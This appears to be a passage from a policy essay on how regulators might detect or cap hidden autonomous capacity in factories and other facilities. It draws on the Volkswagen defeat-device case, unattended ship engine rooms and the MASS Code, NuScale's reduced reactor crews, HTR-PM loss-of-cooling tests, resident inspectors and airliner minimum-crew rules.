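On 25 September 2015, a week after the case became public, EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own testing, but it did not say what the new cycles would be. CARB also announced enhanced testing and said it would look for similar devices across manufacturers. On 2 November both agencies announced evidence of a defeat device in Volkswagen's 3-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. CARB's *Air Resources Board orders Volkswagen, Audi & Porsche to draft recall plan* reports that Audi officials then admitted that those cars contained three undisclosed auxiliary devices. This is fairly good evidence that unpredictable cycles work, although the agencies were by then looking hard at a company that had just confessed. CARB (2015) also told Volkswagen that the screening took substantial resources.

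The European Union had begun its reforms before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements of 15 diesel cars, using data largely from members of a European Commission working group on bringing such tests into type approval. The options included random laboratory cycles and road tests with portable equipment, and the Commission chose road tests. Since September 2017 new types of car have had to pass a test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with city, country and motorway sections. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx in this test, but the EU later cut this margin. The test is much harder for software to recognise than a fixed cycle, but it has published boundaries for conditions such as temperature and altitude, so there are still conditions in which nobody checks the car.

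Since 2016 the EU has also required manufacturers to declare their auxiliary emission strategies in a confidential file for the approval authority. Authorities must now check samples of cars in use, and accredited independent laboratories may do so too.

The Volkswagen case exposed a weakness in the European approval system. Other countries and the Commission had relied largely on the authority that granted an approval to correct any mistakes in it, and that authority had little reason to find fault with its own work. To address this, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each member state to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, one for every 40,000 registered the year before. It also allows the Commission to run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

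Researchers measuring exhaust at the roadside have since found that diesels approved under the on-road rules emit much less NOx than older ones. It is hard to say how much the market checks contributed to this reduction, because the on-road test, stricter limits and better catalysts arrived at nearly the same time.

Court cases about the older cars continue. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. That August the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer cannot escape liability for an unlawful device merely because an authority approved the vehicle.

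The most useful recent case for an autonomy limit is the English High Court's ruling of 10 July 2026 in the *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*. About 1.6 million claimants alleged that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault-Nissan and others had fitted defeat devices. The sample cars dated from 2012 to 2017, and both sides accepted that such cars had to meet the laboratory limits only in the laboratory test. The judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Proof that the controls worked less well elsewhere was not enough. On this reading she rejected most of the claims, except those about a coolant setting in some Mercedes cars and an injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën ones.

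The claimants' lawyers say this reading is much narrower than the one applied elsewhere in Europe and are considering an appeal, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). The judge also concluded that if a broader definition were applied to the same software, most allegations would still fail, but the court would find defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer.

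The High Court also found that analysis on paper would usually not be enough to prove that a strategy weakened the controls, that test data were hard to interpret, and that no method of isolating the effect of one setting was entirely satisfactory. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, puts the expert reports on 20 sample vehicles at 10,000 pages. The court scheduled a further trial on remedies for October 2026.

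### Where the analogy with hidden autonomy breaks down

Regulators took a Volkswagen's laboratory pass as proof that the car ran clean on the road, though the test showed only that it could run clean. A regulator who watches a factory stop after its staff leave could similarly conclude that the factory needs them, when it may only have been set to stop. The remedy for cars was to measure them in ordinary use. Whether that would work for factories depends on why the operator wants a hidden ability to run without staff.

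Volkswagen gained from its road calibration only by using it every day, on every car, in public, where anyone with the right instruments could measure the emissions. An operator who secretly runs a plant without people in order to save on wages is in a similar position. Outside measurement could catch this operator because the savings come from running the plant this way, which leaves traces such as night-time electricity consumption that doesn't match the payroll, or lorries leaving a plant whose workers have gone home.

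If an operator keeps the capacity to run without people in reserve for a war, strike or takeover, outsiders have nothing to measure. The robots stay in the store room and the plant runs on its 40 workers per shift whether or not anybody is looking, so it needs no software to recognise an inspection. Unpredictable test cycles exposed Volkswagen's cheating because its cars switched between two modes, which this plant doesn't do. Outsiders could still observe a rehearsal as they would any other use. A system for running a factory without people is unlikely to work the first time, so its owner would probably want to try it out, though simulation might replace some of those trials.

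Factories are also harder for outsiders to test than cars. West Virginia's team didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because it could get the cars from rental agencies and a private owner. Outsiders can't rent a factory this way, so they would need its operator's permission. Mass-produced robots are more like cars, because a laboratory could buy one anonymously and see what it does when nobody supervises it.

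The duty to declare carries over best, and the American definition could be adapted with few changes. It would cover any element of a plant's design that senses whether people are present or a test is under way, and changes what the machines do as a result. An interlock that stops a line when the workers leave would then have to be declared and justified, and an inspector could ask what the line would do without it. Software that could run the plant alone but is switched off needs its own entry, because it may sense nothing. Volkswagen broke its duty for years, so a declaration alone is weak evidence. The duty is useful because it makes concealment an offence, which a regulator can prove without proving what the concealed feature was for.

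The English ruling shows why that matters. If an autonomy law banned only capacity hidden to deceive an inspector, the operator could answer that the robots are idle because wages are low, and that might be true. The law would do better to ban the capacity itself, whatever the reason for it, and leave intention to the judge who sets the penalty.

Varying the test conditions also helps in staff-withdrawal tests, but only in part. It can expose dependence on staff that an operator has staged for a predictable test, but it cannot reveal an ability to run without staff that is always switched off. For example, a line might be set to stop whenever the badge readers show an empty hall. An inspector could ask all the workers to stay at their posts and touch nothing, which removes their labour but keeps the badge signal. If the line keeps running for longer than its buffers can explain, the workers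 weren't needed. The operator could then also require a button press, and the inspector could have a visitor press the button.

Checks after approval matter more for autonomy than for emissions, because new software can end a plant's need for staff, while a diesel's hardware stays much the same. The European rule of testing one vehicle in 40,000 is a reasonable model for robot fleets, provided the sample also covers the software version in use. Factories differ too much from one another for sampling to work, so a regulator would have to return to each site.

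## Ships approved to run with an empty engine room

A cargo ship may sail with nobody in its engine room if its owner can show that the machinery is safe to leave alone for some hours. Surveyors watch the machinery run unattended at sea and return in later years to check that it still can. This check, which the shipowner wants to pass, is probably the closest thing in existing law to a formal staff-withdrawal test.

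### Replacing the engineer on watch

On early steamships, people shovelled coal into the furnaces and kept the boilers filled by hand. Oil and diesel ended the shovelling, but engineers still stood watch around the clock, commonly four hours on and eight off. They opened valves, started spare pumps and often first noticed trouble by smelling hot oil or feeling an overheated bearing. Without them, a small fuel leak could become a fire, or a cracked seawater pipe could flood the room.

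The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addressed unattended engine rooms in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). The recommendation called for special measures against engine-room fires and unintended flooding. It defined an unattended space as one where equipment replaces the watchkeeper's sight, smell, touch and hearing.

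Binding rules came later, in part E of chapter II-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The amendments containing them took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984). A periodically unattended machinery space holds the main engine and its supporting machinery, and the crew may leave it empty for part of the time. The ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as with engineers in the room. The U.S. Coast Guard's *MSC Guidelines for Periodic Safety Test Procedures* distinguish this from a "minimally attended" plant, which has extensive automation but not enough for everyone to leave.

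Ships usually prove that they meet the SOLAS rules through a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and surveys them. A ship that passes receives a notation, a code added to its class certificate, such as UMS from Lloyd's Register or E0 from the Norwegian society DNV. The main requirements match the watchkeeper's old jobs quite closely:

| Job of the engineer on watch | Replacement |
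|---|---|
| Change the engine's speed when the bridge asks | Direct control from the bridge |
| Start a spare pump or generator when one fails | Automatic start of standby machinery |
| Stop an engine that is about to wreck itself | Automatic shutdown, with an alarm |
| Notice fire | Fire detectors, and monitors for oil mist or hot bearings in large engines |
| Notice water or oil collecting in the bottom of the ship | Level alarms in the bilge wells |

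The remaining requirement is a way to call an engineer, so the system still depends on having engineers aboard. A fault sets off an alarm in the engine room, in the engineers' shared rooms and in the cabin of whoever is on duty that night. If nobody deals with it within a few minutes, a general alarm wakes the other engineers.

Small ships can get permission with much less. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Erklæring vedrørende søknad om drift med periodisk ubemannet maskinrom (UMS)* (2011) is a one-page declaration for unclassed ships under 300 gross tonnage, with yes/no boxes for items such as fire detection, a bilge alarm and an alarm before any automatic stop. The Dutch government's *ItoRO no.17 UMS requirements* acknowledges that smaller ships cannot always meet the full class rules, but states that watching their engine rooms continuously is impossible under acceptable working conditions.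 An empty engine room may therefore reflect very good machinery, or only a crew too small to watch it.

### The trial at sea

Lloyd's Register requires the ship to demonstrate unattended running for four to six hours during its sea trials. Observers record which alarms go off, how often, and any intervention by the crew to operate the machinery. An intervention that the engine needed is the clearest sign of failure, but a plant that sounds an alarm every 20 minutes would also be unfit to leave unattended.

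DNV's rules set a longer design target. A reader's comment under Marine Insight's *What are the essential requirements for unattended machinery space UMS ship* quotes them as requiring enough automation for 24 hours without attendance, or for the ship's longest continuous run if that is shorter. The requirement covers normal service at sea and normal manoeuvres, so it does not apply in a storm or with a damaged engine.

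A few hours without faults would not test most of the equipment, so surveyors also cause faults. They can trip the generator supplying the ship and check whether another starts by itself, connects to the switchboard and restarts the essential pumps. They can simulate low oil pressure at a sensor, raise the float in a bilge well, or leave an alarm unanswered to check that it wakes the other engineers.

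Keeping the notation for unattended machinery spaces takes less work than getting it. Dutch-flagged ships must carry evidence that the crew has tested the unattended-running equipment every four months. DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces* says that owners should preferably show a list at the annual survey with the date each required alarm was last tested. The test plan focuses on automatic shutdowns, the alarms that precede them, standby starts and fire precautions.

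The generator test, which crews call the blackout test, used to be part of DNV's annual survey. Now, under certain conditions, a crew can do it before the survey with no surveyor present, according to DNV's *Testing of standby generators without class attendance*. A surveyor must still witness it at the five-yearly renewal survey, and every year on ships with a record of poor condition or maintenance. The crew can reasonably be trusted with the test because they will be without power if the generator doesn't start. An inspector enforcing a cap could not delegate a test this way, because the staff of a capped plant may lose their jobs if the test shows that the plant can run without them.

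### What six quiet hours prove

Suppose a ship's machinery needs human help at random times, once every M hours on average. The chance that it gets through a trial of t hours without help is then e^(−t/M). A ship that needs help once a day on average has a 78% chance of passing a six-hour trial, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of running for a fortnight without help.

By the same formula, a ship that needs help every two hours on average would still pass a six-hour trial about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a ship needs help no more than once a day would take about 72 hours without an intervention. This calculation understates the evidence from the real trial, because provoked faults reveal things that waiting does not, and surveyors know how similar engines have behaved. On the other hand, filters clog and parts wear, so the need for help probably rises as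 the weeks pass.

Because the trial is short, the US Coast Guard requires a newly automated ship to carry enough crew to staff the engine room continuously until the automation has proved reliable in service.

Buffers also help a ship pass the trial. SOLAS requires two service tanks for each type of fuel that propulsion needs, each big enough for at least eight hours at full power. A six-hour trial could therefore end before the first tank ran dry, so the trial alone would not show whether the tanks refill automatically, as they do on most ships. The rules also require bilge wells large enough to hold the normal drainage of the whole unattended period.

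In everyday service, the engine room is rarely empty for a full day. Knowledge of Sea, a training site for seafarers, describes a shipboard routine with an eight-hour manned period, which has two full log entries, and an unmanned period, which has one. That leaves 16 unmanned hours, which another reader of Marine Insight gives as the maximum for any certified ship. The 16 hours seem to reflect a working pattern rather than a limit of the machinery, since DNV's rule is written for 24 hours.

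During the manned hours the engineers clean filters, fix leaks and replace worn parts, and they leave bigger jobs for port. In the first section's terms, the engine room passes with a threshold near full output and a window of six hours. The notation covers only the engine room of a crewed ship. Over six weeks the ship would probably fail, and it would fail much sooner if the bridge officers left too.

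### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships on which software or remote operators do work that the crew would otherwise do, including ships with no crew on board. Extra automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the code, so a ship with an unattended engine room doesn't necessarily count as autonomous.

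IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the non-mandatory code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, with effect from 1 July. IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

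The code does not specify a minimum number of people. The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) already issues a document that sets the smallest safe crew. Under the code, each remote operations centre should also have such a document for every ship it runs. The documents should state which roles people fill on board and which from the centre. Flag states should consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal running, and the approval may need review if a centre adds a second ship.

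A ship may have nobody on board, but it should always have a human master, who may be in an office on land. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Michael Kei, a vice president of the American classification society ABS, sees this as part of a wider shift in attention from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones (Kei, 2026, in *MASS Momentum*).

The code also lets a flag state treat a remote centre as part of the machinery space, so that the rules on keeping watch can apply to the people there. The committee kept this provision, although its report records the view that more experience was needed first. An engine room could then have a lawful watch with nobody within 500 kilometres. An autonomy limit that used this definition would let an operator meet a staffing rule with people who never enter the plant.

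The code imposes most of the ship's dependence on people. For example, the navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan until the master has approved it, but a single approval under this interlock might cover weeks of sailing. If the ship loses its link to shore after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition meant to keep it from doing harm. The code does not require the ship to stop in this state, and describes a system in a fallback state as continuing to operate at a reduced level.

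An inspector should be able to test fallback responses by cutting the link and recording what the ship does. This would be a real staff-withdrawal test for a ship with no crew, but, like the tests on cars, it would not show how far the ship could have continued.

Approvals of actual ships have moved slowly. The Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* entered commercial service in 2022 with people on board, and its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, planned two years of trials before having it certified as an autonomous ship. It still had a crew after those two years. Japan used four ships and two remote centres in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which is meant to prepare autonomous ships for commercial use. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous container voyage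 from end to end.

A first voyage is weaker evidence than an approval because it shows only that a ship managed one passage, perhaps in good weather and with a crew standing by. Under the code, a certificate comes with a record of how tasks are divided between people and software, and the ship needs a new survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect its systems. The ship should also keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations and automated decisions. An inspector could use these logs to count how often a person had to step in, which would give a direct estimate of M.

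### The same trial under a cap

If a law capped unattended running at eight hours, a plant that ran for 24 hours in a trial like DNV's design case would clearly exceed the cap, once the inspector had allowed for buffers and remote help. But shipowners try to pass because the notation frees their engineers from night watches. The owner of a capped plant could fail on purpose by leaving the standby pumps switched off.

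Some operators will have wanted to show, at another time or to someone else, that their facility can run without people. A factory may have told its insurer or the fire service that it can run safely overnight with nobody inside, and backed this with test results. An inspector with access to those files would see claims that the operator had reason to prove. Firms would learn to stop making such claims once a cap was in force, so the older files would probably be the most useful.

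Equipment meant for an empty building is also a clue that a plant may not need its staff. A plant with people at the machines all night has little need to send alarms to an engineer's bedroom or to restart its own pumps after a power cut. The absence of such equipment proves less, since an operator willing to risk a fire could do without most of the items on the Norwegian form. If ships need checks every few months to confirm that their standby machinery works, hidden autonomous capacity probably needs them too, and each test is a chance for somebody to notice it.

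The SOLAS rule on bilge wells may be the easiest to reverse. It requires wells large enough to hold the normal drainage during the unattended period. A rule for automated facilities could instead forbid tanks, hoppers and parts stores that hold more than a few hours' supply. An inspector can measure a tank without the operator's cooperation in a trial. The limit would work only where people have to do the refilling, so the inspector would also have to check for pumps that refill the tanks automatically.

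## How regulators set the smallest crew for a reactor or an airliner

Nuclear and aviation regulators decide how few people can safely operate a reactor or an airliner and write that number into the law or the licence, whereas a ship's surveyor checks whether an engine room can be left without people overnight. The regulators' number resembles N, the smallest staff a facility needs, but they choose it for safety and give output little weight. A crew large enough to handle a reactor's worst emergency may be much larger than the crew needed to make electricity on an ordinary day.

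### The American rule on reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its rule on operator numbers, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in 1983 so that every shift would have enough licensed people for emergencies as well as normal running. A single running reactor must have at least two senior operators, whose licences let them direct others, and two ordinary operators. Two running reactors that share a control room need at least two senior operators and three ordinary ones. A licensed operator must also be at the controls of every reactor that contains fuel.

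NuScale Power, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The table in the staffing rule covers at most two reactors per control room, and the rule's requirement for an operator at the controls of each reactor would have meant up to 12 operators. In 2015 NuScale proposed six instead.

An applicant who wants fewer operators than the rule demands can ask for an exemption, but must show that the public would be about as safe as under the rule. Persensky, Szabo and colleagues (2005), in *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, set out how the NRC's staff should judge such a request. The argument runs roughly like this:

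1. The applicant describes how the plant will run and lists the conditions it may face, especially those that strain the operators most.
2. It lists the functions that somebody or something must perform, and allocates each to people, to machines or to both.
3. It breaks the human share into tasks and estimates how long each takes and how demanding it is.
4. It groups the tasks into jobs and the jobs into a crew.
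5. It tests that crew under the hardest conditions, normally in a simulator.

NUREG-0711, a more general NRC guide to control rooms, covers similar topics in 12 elements. It calls for applicants to use a simulator that closely matches the real control room and test crews who vary in age, skill and experience and are not chosen for their good performance.

The function allocation would be especially useful to an inspector enforcing an autonomy limit, because it is a signed statement of which jobs are assigned to people. But it records the designer's choices, and the designer may have assigned a job to a person only to please the regulator.

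### Six operators, then three

NuScale tested its crew of six in August 2016. Two crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in a simulator of the 12-module control room, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched. The testing took two weeks, and the NRC audited one of the tests. The NRC later accepted a crew of six.

NuScale then ran a second test, with crews of three. According to the NRC's safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan, one senior operator acted as both shift manager and control room supervisor, while two colleagues worked at the controls. The crews had 30 hours of simulator training, which had included only three of the 20 events in the test.

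The scenarios went beyond the accidents that the plant's design must withstand. In one, a module suffered core damage that the crew could not prevent. Another combined a serious event on a shut-down module with trouble elsewhere. The last affected every module at once, so the crew had to carry out a long series of manual shutdowns.

| | 2016 test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operators | 6 | 3 |
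| Modules | 12 | 12 |
| Separate engineering adviser | yes, one of the six | no |
| Scenarios | 3 | 3 new ones |
| Average situation awareness score | 93% | 97% |

Situation awareness is how well the crew understands what the plant is doing. The crews finished every required task within its time limit. In one run, they left an administrative task undone because a fault on a module was more urgent. Operators rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a scale developed by NASA. The average ratings for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28. The highest single score, 80, was a supervisor's rating of frustration in a scenario where core damage was unavoidable.

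The cut also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC has required on shift since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. NuScale reviewed the advisor's 32 tasks, found that most duplicated the supervisor's work, and gave the rest to the remaining crew. The NRC agreed, partly because the control room's screens automatically track the main safety functions, which is a large part of the advisor's job in an emergency at older plants.

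The NRC's staff questioned the test because all three operators sat in the simulator throughout, although the plan allows one of them to be anywhere on the site. NuScale replied that the crew would have plenty of time, and that the two people who must always be in the control room could stabilise the plant. The staff accepted this because one person can carry out the only two operator actions that the safety analysis requires, and both are needed only after several safety systems have failed.

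In May 2021 the NRC accepted a crew of three, one operator and two senior operators, for a NuScale plant of up to 12 modules. The acceptance holds only if the plant needs no human action in the accidents its design must withstand and the main features of the control room stay the same. The three are only the licensed operators. NuScale assumed that others would fight fires, direct refuelling and telephone the authorities, and a real plant would also need mechanics, chemists and guards. A plant owner would still have to apply for the staffing exemption, and no NuScale plant is running yet.

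The simulator evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because there were only six runs in 2016. If a crew would fail a fraction p of scenarios like these, it would pass all six with probability (1 − p)⁶, which is about 5% when p is 0.39. Most of the NRC's confidence must therefore rest on the plant's design, which requires very little of its operators.

To prepare for the second test, NuScale put the crews of three through the scenarios from 2016. They completed every timed task within the limits, and their average awareness score matched that of the crews of six. Halving the crew made hardly any measurable difference, so at least three of the original six operators were probably unnecessary. The result is only an upper bound on N, because neither test tried two operators. NuScale had no need to try two, because its aim was a crew that passed.

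### Testing whether a smaller crew fails

Under a cap that instead allowed the plant only if it needed six operators, NuScale would have to prove that three would fail. An inspector could use the same simulator but should change almost everything else about the test.

NuScale tested crews with hard scenarios because a crew that can handle core damage can also handle a stuck valve. Under a cap, hard scenarios would favour the applicant, since any crew fails if enough goes wrong. The inspector should start with an ordinary week and raise the difficulty only to find out which events a small crew cannot handle and how often they happen. If three people can run the plant for 51 weeks of the year and fail only during an earthquake, the plant hardly needs six people to keep producing.

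The test crew should be the best available. NUREG-0711 warns against picking good performers because they would make the design look better than it is, but under a cap the risk is that a weak crew makes it look worse. For the same reason, the inspector should repeat the runs until the scores stop improving, since a crew of three that fails on its first day may succeed after a month.

Motivation is harder to deal with. NuScale's operators presumably wanted to do well, but the staff of a capped plant, with their jobs at stake, could deliberately work slowly, miss an alarm or exaggerate their workload. The workload scale relies entirely on what they report. Operators from another company, paid a bonus for each scenario they complete, would be more trustworthy, but they might be hard to find where only a handful of people understand the plant.

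The inspector should then remove one person at a time until the crew fails, and find out which task it failed at. A finding that three people are too few is weak evidence, because three might manage with better screens or a different division of labour. *Staffing in small modular reactors*, a study of licensed operators in a simulator with six reactors, compared two staffing arrangements and found that participants varied in how they organised themselves and assigned responsibility. A finding that someone has to open a particular valve by hand, and that it takes 20 minutes to walk there, is much better evidence, since an inspector can go and look at the valve.

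An inspector can use a simulator to test withdrawing the whole crew from a plant that would be too dangerous to leave unstaffed in reality, but the test is only as reliable as the simulator's software. The NRC's staff read the release notes for changes made to NuScale's simulator between tests, to check that it still matched the design. An operator hiding autonomous capacity would leave the relevant programs out of both the declaration and the simulator, so the release notes would not mention them.

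### A reactor that stays safe by stopping

In mid-2023 researchers from Tsinghua University cut the power to the cooling systems of HTR-PM, a working nuclear plant at Shidao Bay in Shandong, China. The plant has two helium-cooled reactors fuelled by spheres about the size of tennis balls. The researchers tested each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts (MW) of heat. NucNet describes this as full power, although each reactor was designed for 250 MW.

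Without electricity, the helium blowers and feedwater pumps stopped. The test also isolated the steam generators, so heat could not escape by its usual route. The reactor shut down automatically, and according to GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation, only the helium pressure control continued.

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because its fission products continue to decay. For a reactor running at 200 MW, this decay heat starts at roughly 13 MW and is still around 1 MW a day later. In a conventional reactor, it can melt the fuel if the cooling pumps stay off. The helium-cooled HTR-PM produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre of core, which Power Magazine puts at about a thirtieth of the figure for a commercial pressurised water reactor. Heat can therefore reach a cooling system outside the reactor vessel by conduction, radiation and natural circulation of gas before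 the fuel gets too hot. The helium normally leaves the core at about 750 °C, and the designers set a limit of about 1,620 °C for the fuel.

The researchers tracked temperatures inside the reactors over two days and found that both cooled down naturally. The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes "meltdown" test* reports that they did so "without active intervention". This is good evidence that nobody has to act in the first two days after a complete loss of cooling power. However, the staff stayed in place while the pumps were off.

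On 27 March 2024 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) ran a similar test on a smaller, 30 MW reactor. It stopped all the gas circulators at full power without using the shutdown system, and the reactor's output fell to about zero. As this kind of fuel gets hotter, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, so the chain reaction dies away.

Both reactors stayed safe by stopping output. HTR-PM would seem to need nobody for two days if "needs people" meant that the plant becomes dangerous without them. The test can't show whether the plant needs people to maintain output, because the researchers stopped the output themselves by cutting the power. It did not measure how long the plant would go on generating with the power on and the control room empty.

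A reactor might run unattended for quite a long time. A conventional reactor burns one load of fuel for 18 months or more, far longer than any ship's fuel tank lasts. Something around the reactor would probably fail first, such as a leaking pump seal or a blocked filter. The HTR-PM reactor takes in fuel spheres while it runs, so a jam in the fuelling machinery could also end an unattended run. This can't be tested on a working reactor in the United States because the law requires a licensed operator to be at the controls at all times.

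Evidence that a facility is safe without people is still a warning sign when the aim is to limit autonomy. NuScale could cut its crew from six to three because its plant needs no human action in the accidents it must be designed to withstand. Once people are no longer needed for safety, only production work can justify their wages, and the owner has a strong incentive to automate that too.

A reactor's ability to cool itself would also make an inspector's work easier. The operator of a conventional reactor or a chemical works can refuse a staff-withdrawal test on the grounds that it might kill somebody. The owner of a self-cooling reactor would find that harder to argue, and the inspector could empty the control room for a night with little risk to the neighbours.

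### Inspectors who stay

Most inspectors visit and leave, including those who check uranium enrichment plants for signs of weapons work. The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. It began doing so in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after Three Mile Island. The plant must give them a free office and let them onto the site as quickly as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

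Resident inspectors typically start the day in the control room, where they read the operators' logs from the night before and talk with the crew on shift. They attend the morning planning meeting and read the reports workers file when something goes wrong. They also walk through the plant, watch maintenance and equipment tests, and work some nights and weekends.

Over months, a resident inspector learns how a facility normally runs. A visitor sees 40 people at work, while a resident might notice that 12 of them weren't needed on the days they were off sick. Residents also see how often the automation needs human help at night, which would give a direct estimate of M, the average time between human interventions, which a ship's six-hour trial measures poorly. Operators could deceive a visitor, but keeping up the deception every day for several years, with every new employee aware of it, would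 be much harder.

Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors throughout, and the NRC's own review concluded that the agency had failed to put together the signs available to it. The plant's operator did not want this damage, whereas an operator hiding autonomous capacity would be working against the inspectors.

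Cost also limits where a government could use resident inspectors. The United States has about 55 nuclear power sites, so two inspectors at each takes a little over 100 people. Covering every large factory the same way would take many thousands. A government might be able to afford it for a few dozen of the largest data centres or robot factories.

### The plan for a strike

When a labour contract at an American nuclear plant is about to run out, the NRC follows a written inspection procedure to check whether the plant could run safely through a strike. Inspectors read the company's contingency plan and check that enough people with valid operator licences would remain to fill every shift the rules require. Many would be managers and engineers who used to be operators and have kept their licences active. Inspectors also check who would staff the fire brigade and guard the site, whether the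 replacements have had the right training, and how supplies would get past a picket line. If the strike goes ahead, they watch the control room more closely during the handover and the first days.

A strike plan lists which jobs the company thinks it can do without, who could do the rest, and for how long. The company wants the plan to be accurate because it may soon have to rely on it. Changes in output during an actual strike are a different and rarer kind of evidence. But a company can write a plan without having a strike, and an inspector could ask any large factory for its plan.

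Such a plan usually replaces some people with others, so it gives an upper bound on N, as NuScale's tests did. If a factory tells its regulator that it needs 40 people per shift, but its strike plan keeps full output with nine managers, the claim is false. If the plan shuts the factory on the first day, the claim is somewhat more believable, though the company may have chosen a shutdown only to avoid annoying its union. Copies that predate the law would be the most useful, as with the files a factory writes for its insurer.

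### Operators somewhere else

Under the old staffing rule, a single reactor needs four licensed operators on shift. Covering every hour of the year takes about five crews, or roughly 20 people. That is one operator for every 50 MW at a 1,000 MW plant. At a 5 MW plant serving a remote town, it would be one for every 250 kW, and their wages could make the electricity unaffordable.

The NRC's new licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can choose these or the older rules, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Part 53's section on staff, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each applicant to propose a staffing plan, which the NRC approves with the licence. Part 53 has no table of minimum staff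 numbers.

The section separates plants that rely on operators to limit the effects of an accident from "self-reliant" plants, which do not. A plant that relies on operators must support its staffing numbers with human factors analysis. A self-reliant plant can use operators with a simpler general licence, but it needs enough of them to monitor its reactors continually and to have someone responsible for the plant at all times. At both kinds of plant, licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location".

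The phrase does not require that location to be on site. Pillsbury, another law firm, reads the new framework as allowing some remote operation and maintenance, and smaller staffs. Operators of a self-reliant plant must also be able to send out maintenance workers promptly, which suggests that the NRC had in mind operators who might be too far away to do the work themselves. Once the NRC has approved a staffing plan, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the owner to keep that many people until the reactor has permanently closed and its fuel has been removed.

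A self-reliant reactor under these rules would be a clear case of imposed dependence, because the law requires somebody to watch it even though the applicant has to show that it can protect the public without any human action. Applicants must also say how they divide each safety function between people, automation and the physics of the plant. An inspector enforcing an autonomy limit could use this requirement with little change. If it covered production as well as safety functions, applicants would have to declare what the plant can do alone.

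Microreactors, which range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, may get an even lighter regime under Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026. The agency aims to license them quickly and see them deployed in large numbers, with possible uses at remote communities, military bases and disaster sites, according to its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). A reactor would qualify only if the radiation dose at the site boundary in an accident stayed within a low limit, and if it held no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. A presidential order of May 2025 set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

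If the NRC allows autonomous operation, developers will have to prove to it that their reactors can run without operators. An autonomy regulator could simply read their applications, just as it could read those of driverless car makers.

### Why airliners have two pilots

The US and European certification codes for large aircraft leave the size of the crew open. Section 25.1523, which is nearly the same in both, requires the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation, considering how much work each person has and whether they can reach the controls they need. An appendix lists the work as controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, managing the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. Test pilots fly realistic routes, with failures added, and the authority compares their workload with that on aircraft already in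 service. Separate rules for airlines require at least two pilots, even if the aircraft's certificate would allow fewer.

Airliners once had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who looked after the fuel, engines and electrical systems. Automation took over most of that job, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets of the time. Before that, some airlines had flown the Boeing 737 with a crew of three for years, largely because the pilots' union insisted, although the aircraft's certificate required only two. An inspector who counted the crew in those cockpits would have overestimated N by at least one.

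Even two pilots may be more than are needed to fly the aircraft. The appendix lists the collapse of a crew member as a workload factor, so the authority has to consider whether the remaining pilot can cope alone. The second pilot is there partly as a backup and partly to catch the first one's mistakes, and neither purpose is reflected in the distance the aircraft covers.

Manufacturers have therefore asked whether one pilot could rest while the other flies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two ideas. In extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner would have two pilots on board but only one at the controls during cruise. In single-pilot operations, it would have one pilot for the whole flight. Either would have to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

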